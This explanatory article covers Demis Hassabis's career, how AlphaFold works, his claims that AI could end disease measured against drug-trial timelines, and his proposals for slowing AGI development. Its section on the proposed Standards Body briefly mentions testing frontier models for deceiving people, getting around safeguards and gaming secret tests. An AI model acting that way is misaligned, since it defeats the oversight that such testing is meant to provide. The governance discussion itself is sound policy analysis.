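# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on AI curing disease and on going slower

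## Who is Demis Hassabis, and what did AlphaFold do?

Demis Hassabis (born 1976, London) is an artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it, first as a start-up and then as part of Google, until August 2026. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He has publicly argued that AI could help to end disease, and has said he would have preferred the world to approach the most powerful AI more slowly. AlphaFold is his best-known scientific result and the natural evidence for his claim about disease. How well it supports that claim depends on what the system does and how much knowing a protein's shape helps in developing a medicine.

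### From games to DeepMind

Hassabis started playing chess at four and reached master level at 13, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the prize, *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). He programmed video games as a teenager and later earned a doctorate at University College London, where he studied how the brain handles memory and imagination. He has described all of this as preparation for working on AI.

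In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind's business plan to British investors in 2010 as "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He said the investors were confused. By solving intelligence he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. By "everything else" he chiefly meant science and medicine.

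DeepMind began with games because a game has a clear score and a program can play it any number of times. Its first system had to learn the Atari game Pong from only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it could not win a point, but it eventually won one and then began winning whole games. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, partly with strategies that human players had never tried. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had been waiting for that kind of novelty before applying AI to science, and that the AlphaFold project began as soon as the team got home from the match in Seoul. He founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 and became its chief executive.

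His job changed on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganisation of Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In a note that Gruber (2026) quotes, Hassabis said he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" and becoming chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis remains chief executive of Isomorphic, as 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reported.

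Hassabis said he stepped down as CEO to make time for the larger questions about AGI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the move alongside a late flagship model and a series of departures. Both accounts can be true. The dates of his statements matter because he ran one of the leading AI companies until August 2026 and has since been its chair, without daily control of what it builds.

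### The protein problem

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. A cell makes each one as a string of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and the string folds into a three-dimensional shape. That shape largely determines what the protein can do. An enzyme, for instance, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on, and many drugs work by sitting in such a pocket and blocking it.

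In 1961 the American chemist Christian Anfinsen concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines its shape, after finding that a protein he had unfolded folded back the same way every time. In principle, then, anyone who knew the sequence should be able to work out the structure. But Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a protein of just 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10^47 shapes. Trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, yet a cell folds the protein in milliseconds.

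Biologists therefore worked out protein structures by experiment, mostly by firing X-rays at crystallised proteins. Google DeepMind estimates that a single structure can take several years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When Hassabis's team took up the problem, decades of this work had produced about 150,000 structures, while some 200 million proteins were known.

Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures by computer have been able to compare their methods fairly in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined but not yet released. According to the Academy, the best entries were for years about 40 per cent accurate, while a useful prediction needed about 90 per cent. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with almost 60 per cent, but progress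 then stalled. John Jumper, a physicist by training who had recently joined the company, had ideas for a different design, and he and Hassabis led the work to rebuild the system.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The rebuilt system, AlphaFold 2, takes a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the protein. It searches databases for similar sequences, often the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. It also looks for known structures of related proteins, though it can work without them.

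The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to change together over the course of evolution, even when they sit far apart on the string. *Starting at Go*, a review of the field, treats this as one of its foundations. Suppose the 12th amino acid carries a negative charge and the 80th a positive one, and their attraction holds two parts of the protein together. A mutation that flips the charge at position 12 will damage the protein unless position 80 flips as well, so species with one change will tend to have the other. Someone who sees this pattern across many species can guess that positions 12 and 80 are neighbours in the folded shape.

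*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how the network turns such hints into a structure. Alongside the alignment, the network keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, representing how the two relate in space. For a protein of 300 amino acids, this table has 90,000 entries. The network passes both tables through 48 processing blocks in a row, and each block uses the information in each table to update the other.

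It also pushes the pairs to be consistent with one another. If A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Distances that break this rule cannot describe a real object, so the network updates each pair using the triangles that pair forms with each of the remaining amino acids.

A separate part of the network then builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move freely, starts all the pieces at the same point, and shifts and rotates them until they form a structure consistent with the pair table. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the parts that stick out from the protein's backbone, and produces coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens. The whole network then runs three more times, each time using its previous output as part of the input. For some proteins the right shape appears within the first few blocks, but for one small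 protein from the COVID-19 virus, the network kept rearranging its answer almost to the end.

The last output is a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Biologists need this nearly as much as the structure, since a wrong shape that looks right could waste months of laboratory work. Jumper and colleagues checked the score on 10,795 protein chains that were absent from the training data. On the fitted line, a predicted score of 90 corresponded to a true score of about 89. Individual chains scattered around that line, with a correlation of 0.76, so the score is a good but imperfect guide.

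### What it achieved

At the 2020 competition, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across, so the typical error was less than the width of a carbon atom. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein. On a later set of 3,144 full chains with no close relative among the training structures, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, which suggests that the competition result was not just luck.

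The Academy wrote that the 50-year-old challenge was over. That seems fair for a typical single protein, but a little generous for the rest. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2*, a paper on a rival method of preparing the alignments, reports that AlphaFold 2 achieved atomic-level accuracy on two-thirds of the single-domain proteins at CASP14. Jumper and colleagues themselves report that accuracy drops sharply when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the system does much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different proteins.

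DeepMind published AlphaFold's code rather than keeping the system private and charging for it. In July 2021, it also opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge. The database grew to cover nearly all of the 200 million known proteins. Hassabis called the decision to share AlphaFold "obviously the right thing to do", partly because the system had learned from structures that public laboratories had paid for and shared.

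By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. The database alone had over 3.4 million users by March 2026, according to *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* by EMBL, the institute's parent body. Hassabis said at Stanford that three million researchers use AlphaFold "pretty much every day", but EMBL's figure doesn't show how often people use the database.

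In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis calls what AlphaFold 2 produced a "static snapshot" of a protein. Real proteins move, and they work by interacting with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with another protein, DNA, RNA, or a ligand, which is a molecule that binds to it. Most pills contain small molecules of this kind, so this step brought AlphaFold closest to drug design. Hassabis says the system handles these interactions in pairs. A living cell depends on long cascades of them, and he says a working simulation of even a simple yeast cell is still some stages away.

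On 9 October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024) announced that half of the Nobel Prize would go to David Baker of the University of Washington, "for computational protein design", and a quarter each to Hassabis and Jumper, "for protein structure prediction". Baker works in the opposite direction from AlphaFold, starting with a shape that does not exist in nature and finding a sequence that will fold into it. Jumper has since left Google for Anthropic, a rival AI company. The Academy honoured Hassabis and Jumper for a method of predicting structures, and no medicine figured in the award, which matters when people offer the prize as evidence about cures.

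### From a structure to a medicine

A drug company that knows a protein's exact structure still has most of its questions to answer. For example, a protein may be unusually abundant in the brains of people with some form of dementia. AlphaFold can predict its shape, and AlphaFold 3 can suggest how a candidate molecule might bind to it. Neither prediction shows whether the protein causes the dementia or builds up as a result of it. If it is only a result, even a drug that blocks it completely won't help the patient. The molecule may also bind to another protein in the heart or liver and do harm there, or it may never reach the brain. Even a safe molecule that hits the right protein may be given too late in the illness to help, which researchers can find out only by giving it to patients and waiting.

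Drug developers work through these questions in order. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that they believe drives the disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it and modify the promising ones until they have a candidate. Researchers then test the candidate in cells and animals for signs that it works or is toxic. All of this work is preclinical, meaning that it happens before any person takes the drug. If regulators allow human trials, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people in phase 1, often healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety and find a dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for early evidence that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval, and doctors keep watching for rare side effects after the drug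 is on sale.

AlphaFold's contribution falls almost entirely in the preclinical part, and Hassabis's account of where AI works best helps explain why. He told Manyika that he looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, a clear objective, and enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from. Protein folding had all three. Whether a drug will help a particular group of patients is a clear enough objective, but the data come slowly, from people, and no one has a simulator of a person.

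### AlphaFold, frontier models and AGI

AlphaFold is a specialised scientific AI, built for a single task. It cannot write an email or plan an experiment. Training it took little computing power by present standards. Jumper and colleagues used 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about a week and a half.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google's Gemini models are examples. The same model can write software, summarise medical papers and answer questions about tax. When people talk about a race in AI, they usually mean the race to build frontier models.

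AGI would go further. Hassabis defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the interview with Manyika, published in early 2026, he said he did not think the systems of the time were close to AGI, because they lacked true creativity and consistency. In his August note he wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

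General and specialised AI systems overlap a little. AlphaFold 2 relies on transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies today's language models, so work on general systems has contributed to specialised ones. Still, DeepMind had planned to solve intelligence first and then use it for science, but AlphaFold arrived in 2020, without AGI and before the present generation of frontier models.

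## What has he said about ending disease, and how far has the work got?

In April 2025, six months after the Nobel announcement, Hassabis made his best-known remarks about disease on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He made three claims, which news reports have mostly merged into one prediction. He promised much more in some than in others, and some are much easier to check.

### The interview and its headlines

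Hassabis's most modest claim was that AI could speed up drug design. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI could bring this down to "maybe months or maybe even weeks". He also said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with the help of AI, a remark that VentureBeat picked up. He gave a timeframe only when the interviewer asked whether AI could end disease altogether. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) quotes him as replying, "I think that's within reach," and adding, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

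The claim about speed compares the whole process of developing a medicine with one part of it, designing the molecule. The whole process takes roughly ten years, from understanding a target to selling an approved medicine, as Hassabis himself described it in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). If AI cut the design work to a few weeks, patients would get the medicine some years sooner, but they would still have to wait for the trials.

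The claim about the decade changed most as it spread. Business Today's headline kept "could" but dropped "maybe" and "or so". Bizz Buzz's *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Could Eradicate All Diseases within a Decade* (2025) also reworded the quotation about drug design, adding "if we worked hard". Fanatical Futurist (2025) wrote that, according to Hassabis, AI "will be the end of all diseases". Even the broadcaster's own write-up, CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, left out "maybe". Still, Hassabis' original "I don't see why not" was a strong thing to say about ending all disease by around April 2035.

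### How he has put it since

In September 2025 Hassabis told Bloomberg, in *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), that he would like to see drug discovery take months instead of years "in the next couple of years".

His wording on disease as a whole has varied with the occasion in 2026. In February, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an interview in which he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with AI curing major diseases. That is a later date and a smaller goal than ending all disease by 2035. In Isomorphic's funding announcement (2026) in May, he spoke of "our mission to solve all disease" but gave no date. The company's written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee states the same aim, preceded by the words "one day". By July, the Isomorphic Labs website quoted him on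 a softer goal, to "ultimately change what it is possible to treat".

At Stanford he sounded impatient with this kind of talk. In the conversation that McDowell published, he said people in AI should stop discussing a cure for cancer in the hypothetical and "actually cure cancer". But he has not withdrawn the ten-year timeline. In Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, the interviewer said Hassabis thought curing all disease within ten years was possible. Hassabis answered the rest of the question and did not dispute that part.

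### How Isomorphic designs a molecule

Chemists estimate that about 10^60 small molecules could in theory be drugs. The usual way to look for one is to test a library of existing compounds to see which bind to the target protein. These libraries hold between 100,000 and a billion compounds, according to *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so even the largest covers almost none of the possibilities. Chemists then spend years modifying the few compounds that bind.

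Isomorphic tries to do most of this on a computer. Its models predict how a candidate molecule would sit in the target protein and whether the protein would change shape to make room for it. They also estimate how tightly the molecule would bind, since a drug that binds weakly may work only at a dose too high to be safe. The molecule must also be non-toxic, and it must dissolve and pass through cell membranes so that the body can absorb it. These requirements often conflict. For instance, a greasier molecule tends to cross membranes more easily but dissolve less well. The software therefore proposes a batch of molecules, scores them, alters the better ones and scores them again. Chemists then make the most promising ones and test them in the laboratory.

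Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, reported in autumn 2026 that the company's Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, can complete this search in days. That would meet the deadline Hassabis gave Bloomberg if only the search is counted, but getting a drug ready for people takes much longer. Isomorphic began work in 2021 and still had no drugs in human trials five years later, although it spent part of that time building the engine.

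### What the benchmarks measured

The company published results for IsoDDE on 10 February 2026 in its own technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The figures below come from Clinlabint's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is an open-source rival, FEP+ is a physics-based method of calculating binding strength, and P2Rank is an open-source program for finding pockets.

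| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a small molecule on a protein | Runs N' Poses, cases least like the training data | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Place a small molecule on a protein | FoldBench | 75.99% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| Place an antibody on its target | 334 new pairs, strict standard | 39% correct | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Estimate binding strength | FEP+ 4 | correlation 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
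| Estimate binding strength | OpenFE | correlation 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| Find a pocket from the sequence alone | Structures held back from training | score 0.75 of 1 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Find a pocket from the sequence alone | Hidden pockets only | score 0.17 of 1 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The result on unfamiliar molecules is probably the most important for drug design, because a new medicine often involves a new kind of molecule or a protein that nobody has managed to drug. AlphaFold 3 did badly on such cases. IsoDDE gets twice as many right but still gets half wrong.

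Isomorphic Labs also announced that IsoDDE beats "gold-standard physics-based methods" at estimating binding strength. It clearly wins one of the two tests in the table, and the other is close to a tie. Even a tie would be useful, because the physics methods need an experimental structure and a lot of computing time, while IsoDDE works without the structure. All the systems score low on finding hidden pockets, which open only when a molecule binds, but IsoDDE did find one that experimenters had only recently discovered on a protein called cereblon.

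Isomorphic ran these tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them because it has not released the system. Other laboratories could check AlphaFold 2, but for IsoDDE they have only the company's own 27-page account. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of Takeda, a Japanese drug company, wondered how much of the improvement came from private data. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubted that such data mattered much, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

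None of the four tasks tests whether a molecule is toxic or whether the body absorbs it, and none can show whether blocking the target would make a patient better.

### Money, partners and a moving date

Investors have shown few doubts about Isomorphic, which raised $600 million in spring 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reported that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotech that year, and the $5 billion round closed during a sell-off in technology shares.

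The drug companies, which know how often drugs fail, have put in much less up front and arranged to pay mostly for success. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million and Novartis $37.5 million when they signed in 2024, with far larger sums to follow if the research reaches agreed milestones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026. Merck, known as MSD outside North America, followed two days after the $5 billion round, according to TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C*.

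Hassabis told Fortune in early 2026 that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes and planned to have hundreds eventually. Some of its cancer drugs were then in preclinical testing, at a "very early stage". The company also has its own programmes in immunology.

The expected date of Isomorphic's first human trial has slipped by a year. In January 2025 Hassabis said in Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) that the company would "hopefully" have drugs in trials by the end of that year, adding, "That's the plan." In July, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said in Nolan's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (2025) that it was hiring for trials and "getting very close". The year ended without a trial, and at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis gave a new date, the end of 2026, according to Reuters'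 *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He was vaguer with Fortune there, saying that if the preclinical work succeeded, the company would "start going towards clinical trials" by then.

In the Isomorphic Labs (2026) announcement of 17 November, Hassabis uses almost the same language, talking about "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The company reported positive preclinical results but published no data with them, and it did not name the drug it would test first or give a date. A week later, when WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) covered the Merck deal, the first human test was still to come.

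A delay of about a year is common in drug development and, on its own, is little evidence of whether the molecules are any good. This delay matters because the slowest part of the work doesn't start until the first dose.

### The decade on a calendar

BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, found that between 2011 and 2020 phase 1 took an average of 2.3 years, phase 2 took 3.6, phase 3 took 3.3 and the regulator's review took 1.3. If the first volunteer took an Isomorphic drug on 1 January 2027 and the drug moved at that pace, it would finish phase 1 in spring 2029, phase 2 near the end of 2032 and phase 3 in early 2036, and it would be approved in the middle of 2037. In April 2035, ten years after the *60 Minutes* interview, it would still be in phase 3.

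The stages take an average of 10.5 years in total. At that pace, a drug approved in April 2035 would have had its first human dose in autumn 2024, before Hassabis gave the interview.

Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Hassabis and Nolan both put the success rate at about 10 per cent, and BIO's figure was 7.9 per cent for all drugs entering phase 1 and 5.3 per cent for cancer drugs. If all 17 of Isomorphic's programmes reached human trials and one in ten succeeded, the company would have one or two medicines. Three hundred programmes would give about 30, while doctors recognise thousands of diseases.

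Some drugs move much faster than the average. AstraZeneca first gave its lung cancer drug osimertinib to a patient in March 2013 and had US approval by November 2015. It could move that fast because it tested the drug on people whose tumours carried a particular mutation, and doctors could see on a scan within weeks whether a tumour was shrinking. An Isomorphic cancer drug might well be on sale before 2035 for similar reasons. But a trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease has to last long enough to show whether patients decline, and faster computers don't shorten that time.

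Meeting the ten-year timeline would require several changes at once. Most drugs would have to work the first time. Regulators would have to accept early signs of benefit, or perhaps simulations, for many diseases where they now ask for years of follow-up. Researchers would have to find the right targets for diseases whose causes they don't yet understand, by about 2030 to leave any time for trials. Better molecules help mainly with the first of these requirements.

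### What AI-designed drugs from other companies have shown

Other companies are ahead of Isomorphic in the clinic, and their results suggest which of these changes AI might bring about. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that few AI drugs had reached human trials by July 2026. Those few did better than traditional drugs in phase 1, though that advantage might not last in later trials. This is roughly what we would expect if AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing targets, because a wrong target usually shows up only after phase 1.

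Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the best test so far of using AI both to choose a drug's target and to design the drug. It blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, which Insilico reported in 2025, people on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. That is encouraging, since patients with this disease normally get worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly tested safety.

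Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had got further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that relies heavily on physics simulation, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Takeda bought it and reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Drug companies already knew its target, TYK2, so zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but it is much less informative about whether they can find new ways to treat a disease.

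There have been failures too. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the candidate did not get past an early trial.

### The scientists' objections

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in health care, considers himself a Hassabis "superfan". He appears at the start of a harshly titled article in The Information, *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Chris Boshoff, a cancer specialist who leads research at Pfizer, expects AI to spread quietly through drug development instead of transforming it overnight, according to Newsroom America's summary of a December 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. The same article contrasts Boshoff with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who also promises cures within a decade.

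Nickson wrote in his commentary on the June interview that if AI finds a drug in weeks and validation still takes ten years, the cure is still ten years away. Hassabis had told him that a drug must go through clinical trials whatever the model predicts, but also that the search for the molecule is what "takes all the time, and a lot of the cost". BIO's figures don't support that second claim, because the trials and the review alone take about as long as the ten years Hassabis usually gives for the whole process.

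He could give a better answer, that design and trials are connected. Companies spend much of their time and money on drugs that fail, so a method that picked successful drugs more often would speed up medicine even if each trial took as long as before. Murdoch told Nolan that Isomorphic wants to reach the point where researchers are certain a drug will work before they test it in people. Jaderberg makes a related argument in *The Quest to 'Solve All Diseases' with AI*, a podcast from Isomorphic investor Sequoia Capital. He says Isomorphic is building a general engine that it can reuse in any disease area, so it could run many programmes at once.

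That is a reasonable case for expecting more and better drugs. But it depends on a higher success rate in phase 2 and 3 trials, and Isomorphic has no results in humans. The choice of target also remains the weak point. The company seems to know this, since it plans to spend part of the $5 billion on understanding how diseases work.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he hoped to cut the cost of discovering a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions, or even millions. Isomorphic could then sell medicines in rich countries and develop others for diseases of the poor without needing a return. The plan is attractive, but a single large phase 3 trial can cost more than his target.

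## What slower path to AGI does he want?

Hassabis has backed three different ideas that are easy to confuse. He has called for a CERN-like project, in which countries would take the last steps to AGI together. He has said he would probably support a pause if everyone else joined it. And in July 2026 he proposed a Standards Body, a US organisation that would test the most capable models and might one day coordinate a slowdown. Only governments could set up the joint project, and every serious developer in the world would have to agree to the pause, but a few American companies could start the Standards Body by themselves. Over time he has moved towards the Standards Body, which is the easiest of the three to start but would slow AI down the least.

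### A CERN for the last steps

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that few could have afforded alone. Member states pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, and physicists from many countries use the same equipment. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

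Hassabis first used the comparison with CERN in October 2023, when he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see an equivalent for research on AI safety. By early 2025 he was talking about a CERN for AGI itself, together with an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a body like the United Nations to decide how the world should use the technology. This was a more ambitious idea, because a CERN for AGI would have to replace the last part of the race between companies, whereas a safety laboratory could work alongside that race.

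For a joint AGI project modeled on CERN, governments would have to find the money and chips and agree on who controls the result. Companies would have to contribute their best models and researchers and stop doing the same work privately, or the project would just be one more competitor. CERN never faced this problem, because no company was trying to find the Higgs boson first. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would also be dangerous, because the project's models could help someone build a weapon.

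Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and other researchers linked to DeepMind had looked at institutions of this kind in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They described four: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint safety project modelled partly on CERN. The joint project would have done safety research rather than build AGI. Even so, Ho and colleagues worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most needed, and that companies might not give it access to their models. Both problems would be worse for a project meant to build AGI.

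### The answer at Davos

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He said, "I think so." He then brought up the CERN idea and added that it was no use for one company, one country or even the West to act unless the rest of the world agreed at least on minimum standards.

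Hassabis supported a pause only on the condition, built into Chang's question, that everyone would stop and that this could be checked. Meeting that condition is the hard part. He said he would probably argue for a halt, but he did not say that DeepMind would halt anything.

Still, it was close to what protesters had asked of him. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office, asking Hassabis to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major developers did. Such a statement is easy to make but can be useful. Once the head of every company has said he would stop if the others did, nobody can keep claiming that the others would never agree, and the argument moves on to how to verify a halt.

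In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would help. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis supported him. Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", Hindustan Times reported in *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

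Amodei's plan is for a coordinated slowdown, not a pause. It would start with companies in democratic countries and seek international agreements later. Hassabis endorsed the plan's direction without committing to its terms. In doing so, he seemed to accept that some slowing could begin before everyone had joined, which is more than he said at Davos.

China's response shows that the full condition is far from being met. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the American companies of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down. If only the American companies halted, their lead over Chinese companies would be small. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

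### How the Standards Body would work

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis set out his most detailed proposal so far in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away" and that a commercial and geopolitical race was pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He proposed a new testing organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

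The Standards Body would first decide which models to examine by choosing a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and setting a threshold on them. Any model that reached the threshold would count as a frontier model, whether it came from America or China and whether or not its developer had released it openly. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would keep updating the benchmarks, since a score that only the best models reach one year may be ordinary the next.

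Hassabis proposes that developers of frontier models at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kahn gives this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to", so sharing a model a week before release would apparently satisfy his proposal.

Testers would then look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would also check whether people can read the model's reasoning. US government agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. The companies would have a say in designing the early tests, but Hassabis wants the Standards Body to build its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

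Hassabis intends the voluntary stage to be temporary. He wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", companies could soon have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States. He set no date and did not say who would judge whether the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, told a reporter that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear and precise plan for making them mandatory.

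Hassabis mentioned a slowdown in a single clause, writing that the system could become stricter if the situation demanded it, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say who would deem it necessary, what would count as slowing down, or what would happen to a company that refused.

The power to keep a model off the American market would not fill that gap, because it applies to a model's release, while a slowdown has to limit development. Suppose a company finishes training a model, uses it internally for three months to help build the next one, and then submits it for testing a month before release. The testers could stop the release, but the company would already have had three months' use of the model. Hassabis lists control of self-improving systems among the problems ahead, and a test before release would come late for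 dealing with that problem.

The Standards Body would also start in one country and test models that companies had built separately, so it would be quite unlike CERN. It is closer to the standards organisation that Ho and colleagues described, though theirs was international from the start. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) linked the essay to "Plan A", a blueprint from some influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international coordination. But Hassabis does not call for a pause or a delay now. He treats a slowdown as an option for later, and in the same essay he credits competition with speeding up the benefits of AI.

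### Who supported it, and what became of it

The timing helped his proposal. A month earlier, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had already spent months briefing the administration, other AI companies and European officials, and he wanted the Standards Body to be running "before year-end".

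The idea quickly drew support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

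Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the power to block a release. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block dangerous models from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum, modelled on the IAEA, that would certify countries as well as companies.

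Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that the SEC would oversee, and the White House drafted an executive order. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected publicly, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

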